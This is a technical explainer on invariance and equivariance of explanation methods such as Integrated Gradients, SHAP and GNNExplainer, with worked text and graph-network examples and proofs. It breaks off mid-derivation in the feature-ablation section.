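# Invariance and equivariance of explanation methods, and how to test them on text and graph models

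## What invariance and equivariance mean for an explanation

Machine-learning models turn an input (a text, an image, a molecule) into an output using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a particular output off those numbers. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model and an input and tries to account for the model's output on that input. One way to judge these methods relies on the fact that researchers can often prove that certain rearrangements of the input leave the model's output unchanged. A text classifier that only counts words gives the same output whatever order the words come in. A graph neural network, which computes each node's state from its own state and those of its neighbours, can classify a molecule the same way however the software numbers the atoms. An explanation of such a model should be consistent with this fact,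 and the terms invariance and equivariance define what that consistency means.

### A three-word review

A bag-of-words model's output depends only on how often each word occurs. In the simplest version, every word has a fixed weight and the model adds the weights up. Suppose such a model rates film reviews as positive or negative, and its weights are −2 for "dull", 0 for "but" and +3 for "charming". Its output for the review "dull but charming" is then +1, which is mildly positive.

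An attribution is an explanation that scores each input feature for its part in the output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes it as a vector with one number for each feature. In a text, the features are tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model splits its input into. For this review and model, the obvious attribution is (−2, 0, +3), in word order.

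If we reorder the review to "charming but dull", the model adds the same three numbers and the output is still +1, though a human reader may find the new version harsher because it ends on the complaint. The attribution should change from (−2, 0, +3) to (+3, 0, −2), so that each score moves with its word. Keeping the old list would put −2 on "charming" and +3 on "dull", which is the reverse of what the model does. The output is invariant under the reordering, and the correct attribution is equivariant.

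### The definitions

The general definitions come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023). The mathematics behind them comes from geometric deep learning, which studies neural networks through the symmetries of their data.

A symmetry group G is a set of reversible transformations that is closed under composition, meaning that applying any two in succession has the same effect as applying a single transformation from the set. It contains the identity, which changes nothing, and the inverse of each member. For example, the group of all reorderings of three tokens has 3! = 6 members.

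The review is x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), where x₁ is the token in the first position. Each token is a row with one entry per vocabulary word, 1 for the token's own word and 0 for all others, so x is a table with three rows. The group action specifies how each transformation g in the group changes an input, and ρ[g]x is the result. If g moves every token one place to the right and brings the last one to the front, then ρ[g](x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₃, x₁, x₂), and the review becomes "charming dull but". Since g only shuffles rows, ρ[g] is a permutation matrix, a square table of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column.

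The action has to respect composition. Suppose h exchanges the first and last tokens. Applying g and then h gives (x₂, x₁, x₃), or "but dull charming", which is also one of the six orders. Applying the single permutation h∘g must give the same result, so ρ[h∘g] = ρ[h]ρ[g].

A model f is invariant under G if

f(ρ[g]x) = f(x) for every g in G and every input x.

The bag-of-words model satisfies this because it first adds up the rows of x to get word counts, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The model remains invariant whatever layers come after the counts.

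Let e(x) stand for the explanation of the model's output on x. The explanation is invariant if e(ρ[g]x) = e(x), and equivariant if

e(ρ[g]x) = ρ'[g]e(x),

again for every g and every x. Here ρ' is the action of the group on explanations. It carries a prime because an explanation need not have the same shape as an input. The review is a table with three long rows and its attribution is a list of three numbers, so ρ'[g] shuffles numbers where ρ[g] shuffles rows, and turns (−2, 0, +3) into (+3, −2, 0). If a method scored pairs of tokens, e(x) would be a three-by-three table, and ρ'[g] would have to reorder its rows and columns together. Scores for the edges of a graph behave in this way, since an edge is a pair of nodes.

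For an equivariant method, reordering the review and then explaining it gives the same result as explaining it and then reordering the scores. If ρ'[g] leaves every explanation unchanged, the equivariance equation reduces to e(ρ[g]x) = e(x), so invariance is a special case of equivariance. Both equations are reasonable requirements only where f is itself invariant. If f depends on word order, "dull" may deserve a different score at the start of a review than at the end.

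### Which property to expect of which explanation

Whether an explanation should be invariant or equivariant depends on what its entries refer to. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat three kinds of explanation, including attributions.

| Explanation | What it returns | What one entry refers to | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores (attributions) | A score for each token, node or edge | A place in the input | Equivariance |
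| Influential training examples | A score for each training example | An item in the training set | Invariance |
| Concept detectors | Present or absent, for each concept | A concept that the user has chosen | Invariance |

When the features of an input are reordered, their scores must move with them. The scores of influential training examples should stay the same, because those examples are not tied to positions in the input. Suppose a method ranks training review number 812 as the most important influence on the model's verdict for "dull but charming". Shuffling the three words does not renumber the training set, and the model ignores word order, so review 812 should keep its score.

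The argument for invariant concept detectors is that a symmetry preserves the information in the input, so it should not make any concept appear or disappear. In their experiments on molecules, Crabbé and van der Schaar used concepts such as the presence of a nitroso group (a nitrogen atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom), which renumbering the atoms does not remove. The argument needs more care with text, because shuffling a sentence can destroy its irony for a human reader. But this kind of detector is supposed to report how the model represents the input, and a bag-of-words model uses only word counts. Whether a transformation preserves the relevant information therefore depends on the model. If a detector for a bag-of-words model gives a different result when the words are shuffled, it has picked up something that cannot affect the model's output.

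### The explanation methods

Gradient saliency scores each input entry by the partial derivative of the output with respect to it, that is, by how fast the output changes when the entry changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulates such derivatives along the straight line from a baseline x̄ to the input. The baseline is a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image or a text of all-zero rows. The score of feature i is

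(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα,

and the scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄). Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records how far the output falls.

Shapley-based methods switch features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, and average the change in output from each feature's switch over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family on this idea. One member, GradientSHAP, estimates Expected Gradients by drawing baselines at random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes Expected Gradients as Integrated Gradients with an expectation over baselines in place of a single baseline.

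*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which samples inputs near the one in question, runs the model on them, fits a sparse linear model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as scores. The sampling is random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the result.

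Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to the model's behaviour on a test input. They combine the gradients of the model's loss (its error measure) on the training example and on the test input, weighting by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Concept activation vectors come from a linear classifier that a user trains on the model's internal state to tell inputs with a concept from inputs without it. GNNExplainer, a method for graph neural networks, starts with a random weight for each edge and adjusts the weights by gradient descent until a small set of edges is enough to keep the prediction.

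On the additive review model, with an all-zero baseline, gradient saliency (read at the entry for the word present), Integrated Gradients, ablation and exact Shapley values all return (−2, 0, +3). Their scores differ once features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients assigns (1, 0) and the Shapley calculation assigns (½, ½). Ablation assigns (1, 1), because setting either input to zero lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. Swapping the two inputs leaves the minimum unchanged and swaps the two scores under each of these three methods, so all three are equivariant here even though they explain the same output differently.

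### Faithfulness and plausibility

Equivariance is therefore different from correctness, which is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose a faulty training set had left the review model with a weight of +4 on "but" and weights near zero on the other two words. An attribution that highlighted "charming" would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful attribution would assign nearly all the importance to "but", and most readers would think it was wrong.

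Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and they use a hypothetical example to show how an evaluation could fail to reveal the mistake. An explanation system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because the more plausible explanations accompany the correct predictions, yet every explanation is false by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of quality. A symmetry test requires no such judgements, since it needs only the model, the explanation method and the group.

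They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They want a measure of degree instead, for a particular model and task or for a region of inputs. No single measure has become standard. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the field and found that researchers had formalised faithfulness in several ways, including how closely the explanation approximates the model's outputs and whether it leaves out anything important.

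The link between symmetry and faithfulness depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, which says that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, if a model treats a reordered review as the same review, an explanation that changes in substance misdescribes the model's reasoning in at least one of the two cases. Jacovi and Goldberg list the assumption as one that researchers rely on, without endorsing it themselves. It is open to doubt because a network could in principle reach the same output through different internal computations.

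### Other things called invariance

Chen and colleagues complain that papers on explanation use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. "Invariance", for example, has at least three other closely related meanings.

Many authors want an explanation to change little when the input changes slightly. A common measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest distance between e(x′) and e(x) over all inputs x′ within a radius r of x. (The constant-shift test, which moves every input by the same amount while leaving the predictions unchanged, is related.) Max-sensitivity is a poor test of how explanations respond to reordering. In the table of zeros and ones, "dull but charming" is a distance of 2 from both "charming but dull" and "superb but tedious", so any radius that includes the reordering also includes the change of words. The correct attributions for the two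 orders, (−2, 0, +3) and (+3, 0, −2), are about 7.1 apart. With a radius of 2 or more, max-sensitivity would count this difference as severe instability, although equivariance requires it.

Implementation invariance concerns changes to the model while the input stays fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs on all inputs, and require a method to return identical attributions for both. For example, one network might add the word weights, while another doubles each weight and halves the total. Checking whether methods treat such pairs alike requires a separate test.

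Invariance has another sense in research on changes in the data, such as when a model receives images from a source unlike its training set. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that trains models to keep their explanations consistent across such shifts. These shifts don't form a mathematical group, because they are differences between whole datasets and cannot be composed or undone.

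"Equivariance" also has another meaning. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses "inference equivariance" for a match between a model and a person. It holds if translating the input into the person's own terms and predicting with their mental model gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output. The equation still sets the results of two sequences of steps equal, but it concerns whether someone can predict the model and doesn't involve rearranging the input.

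### Where the idea comes from

Attribution theory had a narrower condition related to equivariance before it had the general notion. Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution method symmetry-preserving if two variables receive equal scores whenever swapping them does not change the function and their values are equal in both the input and the baseline. In the review "dull dull film", this requires the two copies of "dull" to receive equal scores. It requires nothing for "dull but charming", because no two tokens are the same. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls a condition of this kind weak symmetry and adds a strong version, which requires attributions to reflect the function's symmetry on all inputs.

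The equivariance of explanations was first measured on images. In 2021, Wang and Wang proposed the self-consistency score in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*. They apply a random affine transformation (a rotation, shift, scaling or shear) to an image, then compute the cosine similarity between the explanation of the transformed image and the transformed explanation of the original. The score is the average over images and transformations. They reasoned that an explanation should still indicate the same predictive mechanism after the transformation, while its location moves with the image. Rotating an image leaves empty corners that the software fills with zeros, so Wang and Wang had to mask those areas before comparing explanations. Reordering tokens requires no mask because no tokens are lost.

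Wang and Wang mainly wanted to build a classifier with equivariant explanations, and the self-consistency score was one of several contributions. Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the idea to existing explanation methods. They replaced affine transformations with any finite symmetry group, which allowed them to include changes in token order and node numbering. They also added the invariance condition so that the same test could cover training-example and concept explanations. They present their equivariance measure as a generalisation of the self-consistency score.

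Jiao and colleagues have since used the equivariance condition as a training signal for image classifiers. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this training raised the attribution stability of one vision model from 0.14 to 0.27. They also warn that unfaithful heatmaps can agree across two images even when the model relies on different evidence in each.

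## Checking the model's own symmetry first

The equations for invariant and equivariant explanations assume that the model itself is invariant, so a tester has to check the model first. Suppose a second version of the review model gives the last word double weight. "Dull but charming" then scores −2 + 0 + 6 = +4, and "charming but dull" scores 3 + 0 − 4 = −1. The correct attributions are (−2, 0, +6) and (+3, 0, −4). A tester who assumed that word order did not matter would expect (+6, 0, −2) for the second review. The cosine similarity between that expectation and the correct attribution is 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the tester would blame the explanation method for a mismatch caused by the model.

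For this reason, Crabbé and van der Schaar define their scores for invariant models. They say the scores can also be computed for other models, but that explanations of those models should not be exactly invariant or equivariant.

### The procedure

The tester first specifies the exact transformation. "Shuffling the text" could mean reordering characters, words, tokens or sentences, and a model may be invariant to one of these but not the others. For a bag-of-words model, the group is all reorderings of the tokens, and the tester should shuffle after tokenisation. Shuffling words before tokenisation can produce different tokens, because many tokenisers encode a word differently at the start of a text than after a space.

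Next, the tester writes down how the transformation acts on every tensor (array of numbers) that the model receives. A text classifier may take token and position numbers and a mask that separates real tokens from padding. A graph classifier takes node features, a list of edges and often edge attributes. If the transformation misses one of these, the model may receive a different input from the one the tester intended.

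Anything random in the model has to be turned off during the comparison. Dropout, which sets a random share of a layer's units to zero during training, is a common example. The graph network that Crabbé and van der Schaar train on molecules applies dropout at a rate of 0.5 to a layer of 32 units. If dropout stays on and all 32 units are active, two runs drop the same units with probability 2⁻³², about one in four billion, so the outputs would almost certainly differ even on the same graph. Running the model twice on the untransformed input reveals the problem. Explanation software can also alter a model. In *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) give each explanation method a fresh copy of the network because GNNExplainer installs edge masks and leaves them in place.

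The tester then compares the outputs before and after the transformation. Class labels are too coarse, since an output can change a lot while the predicted class stays the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the cosine similarity between the two vectors of class probabilities, which equals 1 only if the vectors are the same. However, it is not very sensitive, as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.991. For logits, the raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities, cosine similarity can equal 1 even when the probabilities differ. The logits (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, although the probability of the second class rises from 73% to 88%. The largest absolute difference between logits is a stricter measure.

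Even an exactly invariant model can give slightly different outputs, because computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the terms. In float32, a standard 32-bit number format in machine learning, adding 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216, while 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 gives 16,777,218. Xu and colleagues compared outputs that should be identical and found that 4 of 884 pairs differed, each by exactly 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.000015. That is the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers from 128 to 256. Near 1 the gap is 128 times smaller, so the test's tolerance should scale with the size of the outputs.

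A workable rule is to allow a difference of up to 10⁻⁵ times the largest logit and to rerun any failed check in 64-bit arithmetic. The rerun shrinks rounding error by a factor of about 500 million but doesn't change the size of a real dependence on order.

### Text: why word order drops out

A bag-of-words classifier has the form

f(x) = g(Σₜ onehot(xₜ)),

where the sum runs over positions t = 1 to T, onehot(xₜ) is the row for the token at position t, and g is any function of the resulting counts. Let π be a reordering of the positions. The output for the reordered text is g(Σₜ onehot(x_π(t))). Because π takes each position exactly once, writing s = π(t) turns the sum into Σₛ onehot(xₛ), which has the same terms in a different order. The counts are therefore the same, and so is the output. Word counts are small whole numbers, which float32 stores exactly, so the counts should agree to the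 last bit. A model that averages learned word vectors does need a tolerance.

Several implementation details break the proof:

- N-gram features count runs of adjacent words. With pairs, "dull but charming" contains "dull but" and "but charming", and "charming but dull" contains neither.
- Truncation has to come before the shuffle. Crabbé and van der Schaar cap film reviews at 128 tokens. If a tester shuffled a 200-token review and then cut it to 128, only about 82 of the 128 tokens in the original input would survive on average.
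- Position embeddings are vectors that a network adds to the tokens to mark their places. They do no harm if the model simply adds everything up, since the position vectors have the same total in every order. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process each token together with its position vector in nonlinear steps, and there the order affects the output.
- Causal masks restrict each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. "Dull" can draw on one token in "dull but charming" and on three in "charming but dull", so a model with a causal mask can depend on order even without position embeddings.
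- Padding fills short texts up to a common length. Suppose a 100-token review occupies 128 places and the tester shuffles all of them but leaves the padding mask where it was. On average, about 22 real tokens land in places that the model ignores. Either the mask has to move with the tokens or the shuffle has to stay within the first 100 places.

### Graphs: why the numbering drops out

The nodes of a graph have no inherent order, but a computer has to store them in one. Suppose the molecule fragment C=N–O is stored as carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, with a double bond between nodes 1 and 2 and a single bond between nodes 2 and 3. Let the relabelling g send node 1 to 2, node 2 to 3 and node 3 to 1. The feature rows are now in the order oxygen, carbon, nitrogen. The double bond now joins nodes 2 and 3, and the single bond joins nodes 3 and 1. If the model predicts a property of the nitrogen atom,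 the index of the target node changes from 2 to 3. In general, the new features are x′(u) = x(g⁻¹(u)) and the new edge data are a′(u, v) = a(g⁻¹(u), g⁻¹(v)).

If the tester permutes the features but leaves the edge list alone, the stored molecule changes from C=N–O to O=C–N. With the hydrogen atoms filled in, the first is formaldoxime and the second is formamide. These are different compounds, so a good model may well give them different outputs.

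Most graph networks use message passing, in which each layer updates every node by the rule

new zᵢ = F(zᵢ, {{(zⱼ, wᵢⱼ) : j is a neighbour of i}}).

Here zᵢ is the state of node i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j, and the double braces mark a multiset, an unordered collection that keeps repeats. Cordonnier, Keriven and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Message-Passing Graph Neural Networks with Generic Aggregation*, prove by induction over layers that, for any relabelling g, such a network always gives node g(i) in the relabelled graph the same state as node i in the original.

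The claim holds before the first layer because the features moved with their nodes. Suppose it holds before some layer. The neighbours of g(i) are exactly the nodes g(j) for which j is a neighbour of i, and the edge weights moved with their endpoints. F therefore receives the same state and the same multiset for g(i) as for i, and returns the same new state. So the claim also holds after that layer, and by induction it holds after every layer.

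The node states are now equivariant. To classify a whole graph, the network pools the final states into one vector, for example by adding them up. Pooling also takes a multiset, which is the same for both numberings, so the output is invariant. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) identifies pooling as the only stage where the network collapses equivariant information into a description of the whole graph. The proof covers sums, averages, attention and maximums. Xu and colleagues use the same induction for automorphisms, the relabellings that map a graph onto itself.

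For example, suppose the carbon, nitrogen and oxygen in the three-atom fragment start with the values 1, 2 and 4. F adds the neighbours' values to each node's own value, counting a neighbour's value twice across the double bond and once across the single bond. The new states are 5, 8 and 6, which sum to 19. The correct relabelling produces 6, 5 and 8, which also sum to 19. The faulty relabelling, which keeps the old edge list, produces 6, 11 and 3, which sum to 20.

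### Graph features that break the symmetry

Message passing produces the same output for some graphs that differ, so developers often add extra node features, such as a unique identifier for each node. An identifier that the dataset stores as a feature moves with its node and doesn't affect a relabelling test. But if the code derives the identifier from the row number, relabelling gives nodes new identifiers and the output can change. Even stored identifiers are arbitrary, so a thorough check also reassigns them.

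A graph network can use node identifiers and still be exactly invariant to their values. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, construct a three-layer network that detects triangles. Its first two layers pass identifiers along the edges, and the last layer checks only whether two identifiers are equal, so their values don't affect the output. They also prove that if every layer is invariant to the identifiers, the network can do no more than one without them.

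Random node features raise a similar problem. *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (2026) treats unique identifiers as a special case of random features, and notes that drawing features from a continuous distribution can produce infinitely many representations of one graph. Fixing the random seed does not solve this, because the same seed gives row 1 the same number whichever atom is stored there. The tester has to save the random features and permute them with the nodes.

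Averaging the output over all assignments of identifiers would remove the dependence, but *Expressive Sign Equivariant Networks for Spectral Geometric Learning* (2023) notes that n nodes have n! assignments, which is 3,628,800 for a graph of ten. *On the Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* (2021) describes a design that needs less computation. It marks one node at a time, runs a network for each and averages the results, so a graph of ten nodes needs ten runs.

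Some positional encodings break the symmetry less visibly. A common choice is the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the nodes are connected. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate per node. Ma, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Laplacian Canonization*, show that permuting the nodes permutes these coordinates in the same way. However, the eigenvectors are not unique. If u is an eigenvector, so is −u, and when several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, any rotation of them within the space they span is equally valid. The software's choice among these can change when the nodes are renumbered. A network can then produce different outputs for the same graph, as *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) points out.

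*Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) handles the sign ambiguity by using networks that give the same result for an eigenvector u and for −u by construction. Ma and colleagues choose one direction by a fixed rule before the network runs, which works for more than 90% of eigenvectors on three molecular datasets. No rule can work for all eigenvectors. For two connected nodes with u = (1, −1), exchanging the nodes gives (−1, 1), which is −u, so a rule that always picks the same sign returns (1, −1) both times and the values don't move with the nodes. A test of the complete system should recompute the encoding after each relabelling, because carrying over the old encoding tests only the network.

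### Symmetry by architecture and symmetry by training

The two proofs above cover every input and every setting of the weights. Data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the inputs, can also encourage symmetry but offers no such guarantee.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues measured how much graph networks' predictions depend on random node identifiers. They trained three kinds of graph network on four datasets, giving each node 64 random features as its identifier and drawing new identifiers in every pass through the training data. Their invariance ratio is the share of identifier assignments that lead to the model's most common label for an input, which they estimated from 10,000 draws per example. A ratio of 1 means that the label never changes. Most ratios fell during training. In a wider comparison, some came close to 0.5, the lowest possible value with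 two classes, at which a random draw of identifiers is equally likely to produce either label.

They then penalized differences between the final-layer outputs under two random assignments, which raised the ratios, in some cases to 1. Even a ratio of 1 does not prove invariance. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show that a function can be invariant on one set of graphs and not on another, so a check on training data alone is not enough. Random sampling can also miss failures. If 1% of reorderings change a model's output on some input, a test of 50 random reorderings will include none of them about 60% of the time. Crabbé and van der Schaar also found, with image and heartbeat classifiers, that near-invariant outputs do not guarantee near-equivariant attributions.

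### Paraphrases and synonyms

Paraphrasing does not form a group, although it is meant to preserve meaning and so seems like a natural symmetry for text. If a review contains both "film" and "movie", replacing every "film" with "movie" cannot be undone, because the result doesn't show which "movie" used to be "film". Meaning can also drift when a tester chains near-synonyms: "charming" may become "pleasant" and then "inoffensive". Swapping "film" and "movie" wherever either occurs is reversible, and together with the identity it forms a group. But a bag-of-words model that gives the two words different weights is not invariant under the swap.

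Paraphrasing also makes attributions hard to compare. If "dull but charming" becomes "it has charm, though it drags", three words become six. "Drags" corresponds roughly to "dull", but "charming" has become "has charm", and neither "it" corresponds to anything in the original, so there is no rule ρ′ that turns the three original scores into the six that the test should expect.

Different scores for matching phrases need not be an error, even if a tester keeps only paraphrases that leave the output unchanged and matches the phrases by hand. Suppose the additive review model has weights of +1.5 for "charm", −0.5 for "drags" and 0 for the other four words. The output is +1, the same as for "dull but charming", but the correct score for "charm" is +1.5, half the +3 that "charming" received.

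### Choosing a test

| Result of the model check | Typical cases | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact symmetry: a proof applies and outputs agree up to rounding | Bag-of-words models; message passing with an order-free pooling step | Invariance or equivariance score, with 1 as the expected value |
| Approximate symmetry: outputs change by a little more than rounding | Models trained on transformed copies of their inputs | The same scores, reported beside the change in the model's output, with no requirement to reach 1 |
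| No symmetry: outputs change substantially, or the transformations form no group | N-gram models; most transformers under token shuffling; paraphrases | Direct tests of faithfulness, such as deleting high-scoring tokens and measuring the change in output |

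## Which explanation methods pass by proof

We can prove that many explanation methods are equivariant with one short argument, so tests only need to confirm that the software matches the mathematics. We treat a method as a function e(f, x) of the model f and the input x, and consider how the explanation should change when we relabel both.

Let g·f be the model f∘ρ[g]⁻¹, which undoes the transformation g and then applies f. Take the review model that doubles the weight of the last word, and let g bring the last token to the front. Then g·f doubles the weight of the first word. It gives "charming dull but" an output of +4, as f does for "dull but charming". The two problems differ only in how they number the positions, so the scores (−2, 0, +6) should become (+6, −2, 0). A method treats relabelled problems alike if

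e(g·f, ρ[g]x) = ρ′[g]e(f, x).

The requirement e(g·f, ρ[g]x) = ρ′[g]e(f, x), where (g·f)(x) = f(ρ[g]⁻¹x), is sensible for any model, including one that depends on word order. If f is invariant, then f(ρ[g]⁻¹x) = f(x) for every x, so g·f and f are the same function. Replacing g·f with f gives e(f, ρ[g]x) = ρ′[g]e(f, x), so the explanation is equivariant. It is invariant in the special case where ρ′[g] is the identity for every g.

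So when a method fails on an exactly invariant model, its result must depend on something besides f and x, such as a baseline, a random seed or an array index. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a method that depends on array index. It switches the features on in the fixed order x₁, x₂, x₃ and scores each by the resulting change in output. For the product x₁x₂x₃ with all three inputs equal to 1, the output doesn't change until x₃ is switched on, so the scores are (0, 0, 1). Reordering the features changes neither the function nor the input, so an equivariant method must give all three the same score.

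*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a method that takes a causal graph of the features as an extra input alongside the model. Two interchangeable features are guaranteed equal scores only if they also have the same parents and children in that graph and the mechanisms linking them to the rest of the graph are symmetric.

Substituting f for g·f also assumes that the method depends only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through a network layer by layer, can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley calculation one layer at a time, has the same weakness. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this by analogy, using the same product and a zero baseline. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the scores are (¼, ¼, ½), and if it computes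 x₁(x₂x₃), they are (½, ¼, ¼). Exchanging x₁ and x₃ turns one network into the other. The proof covers such methods only if relabelling gives back the same network, step by step. A bag-of-words network meets this condition because it adds up all positions in a single step.

### Gradient saliency

The gradient obeys a rule that holds for any invariant, differentiable f and any invertible matrix ρ. Differentiate both sides of f(ρx) = f(x) with respect to x. By the chain rule, the left side gives ρᵀ∇f(ρx), where ρᵀ is the transpose of ρ, and the right side gives ∇f(x). Multiplying by the inverse of ρᵀ gives

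∇f(ρx) = ρ⁻ᵀ∇f(x).

Equivariance with ρ′ = ρ requires the gradient to transform by ρ instead of ρ⁻ᵀ. The two are equal when ρ is orthogonal (its transpose is its inverse), as with rotations, reflections and permutations. Gradient saliency is therefore equivariant under any reordering of tokens or nodes.

Without orthogonality, saliency can fail equivariance with ρ′ = ρ. Suppose a purse holds x₁ one-euro coins and x₂ two-euro coins, so its value is f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂. Let ρ exchange the values held in the two denominations, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (2x₂, x₁/2). The purse (6, 1) becomes (2, 3), and both are worth 8 euros. The gradient is (1, 2) for both purses, but equivariance with ρ′ = ρ would require it to change to (4, ½). The gradient is correct, since an extra coin still adds one or two euros, so the mistake is expecting scores to transform like inputs. With ρ′ = ρ⁻ᵀ, which also respects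 composition, saliency passes for every invertible linear action.

The rule also requires the derivative to exist. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no derivative where its inputs are equal, and some software then assigns the whole gradient to the first input. At (2, 2), the scores should be equal because swapping the inputs changes nothing, but this software returns (1, 0), so the explanation depends on the order of the inputs in the array.

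### Integrated Gradients

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove equivariance for Integrated Gradients under two further assumptions: ρ is a permutation and the baseline is invariant, ρx̄ = x̄. In vector form, the method is

e(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Now apply it to ρx.

1. Because x̄ = ρx̄, the difference ρx − x̄ equals ρ(x − x̄). For the same reason, each point x̄ + t(ρx − x̄) on the new path equals ρ applied to the matching point x̄ + t(x − x̄) on the old one.
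2. Because f is invariant and ρ is orthogonal, the gradient at each new point is ρ times the gradient at the old point. Integration is linear, so ρ comes out of the integral.
3. Because ρ is a permutation, ρa ⊙ ρb = ρ(a ⊙ b) for any lists a and b. The two factors of ρ combine into one, and e(ρx) = ρe(x).

The third step needs more than orthogonality. Let f(x) = x₁² + x₂², and let ρ be the quarter turn that sends (1, 2) to (−2, 1). The gradient makes the same turn, from (2, 4) to (−4, 2). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline goes from (1, 4) to (4, 1) instead of (−4, 1), because it multiplies the input by the average gradient and their minus signs cancel.

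The proof holds for any weighting of the points along the path that is the same for every input. If all the weight is at the end and the baseline is zero, the method is gradient times input, which multiplies each input entry by its derivative. If the weight is on a finite set of points, the method is the sum that software computes in place of the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this sum usually takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. A 20-point sum may be far from the true integral and still be exactly equivariant.

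### Other paths from baseline to input

Several newer methods replace the straight line with another path. Step 1 then holds only if rearranging the problem rearranges the path in the same way. Blur Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as losing symmetry because this path is not permutation-equivariant: blurring mixes neighbouring pixels, and a shuffle gives most pixels new neighbours.

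Guided Integrated Gradients changes the features with the smallest gradients first, and the same taxonomy lists it as losing symmetry too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, warn that any path that depends on the data can break equivariance. By the general argument, such a path preserves equivariance if the rule that computes it uses only f, x and x̄ and never uses an index, for instance to break a tie between two equal gradients.

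Kim and colleagues' own method arranges the difference between input and baseline as a matrix, breaks it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition, and introduces the patterns with the largest singular values first. They prove equivariance for quarter-turn rotations and reflections of an image, which don't change the singular values. Reordering the rows of a matrix of tokens doesn't change them either, so the proof extends to text. It does not extend to arbitrary reordering of individual entries, which can change the singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 1 and 1, but swapping the two entries in its second column gives rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), with singular values √2 and 0.

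Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry in their narrower sense, which requires equal scores for interchangeable features with equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. It restores uniqueness among monotone paths by adding a second condition about units of measurement, called affine scale invariance.

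With an invariant baseline, equivariance implies this narrower property. If features i and k have equal values, swapping them leaves x unchanged, so swapping their scores must leave e(x) unchanged, which means the two scores are equal. Strong symmetry, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* describes it, goes beyond equivariance by requiring a method to give the two inputs of f(x, y) = x + y equal scores whatever their values. For this function, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns (1, 3) at (1, 3) and (3, 1) at (3, 1), which is equivariant but violates strong symmetry.

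### Feature ablation

Ablation needs no derivatives, so its proof also covers decision trees and models that a tester can only query. Let rᵢ(x) be the input x with feature i set to its baseline value. The score of feature i is f(x) − f(rᵢ(x)). A permutation ρ puts the old feature π(i) in position i. Blanking position i after the shuffle gives the same result as blanking π(i) first and then shuffling:

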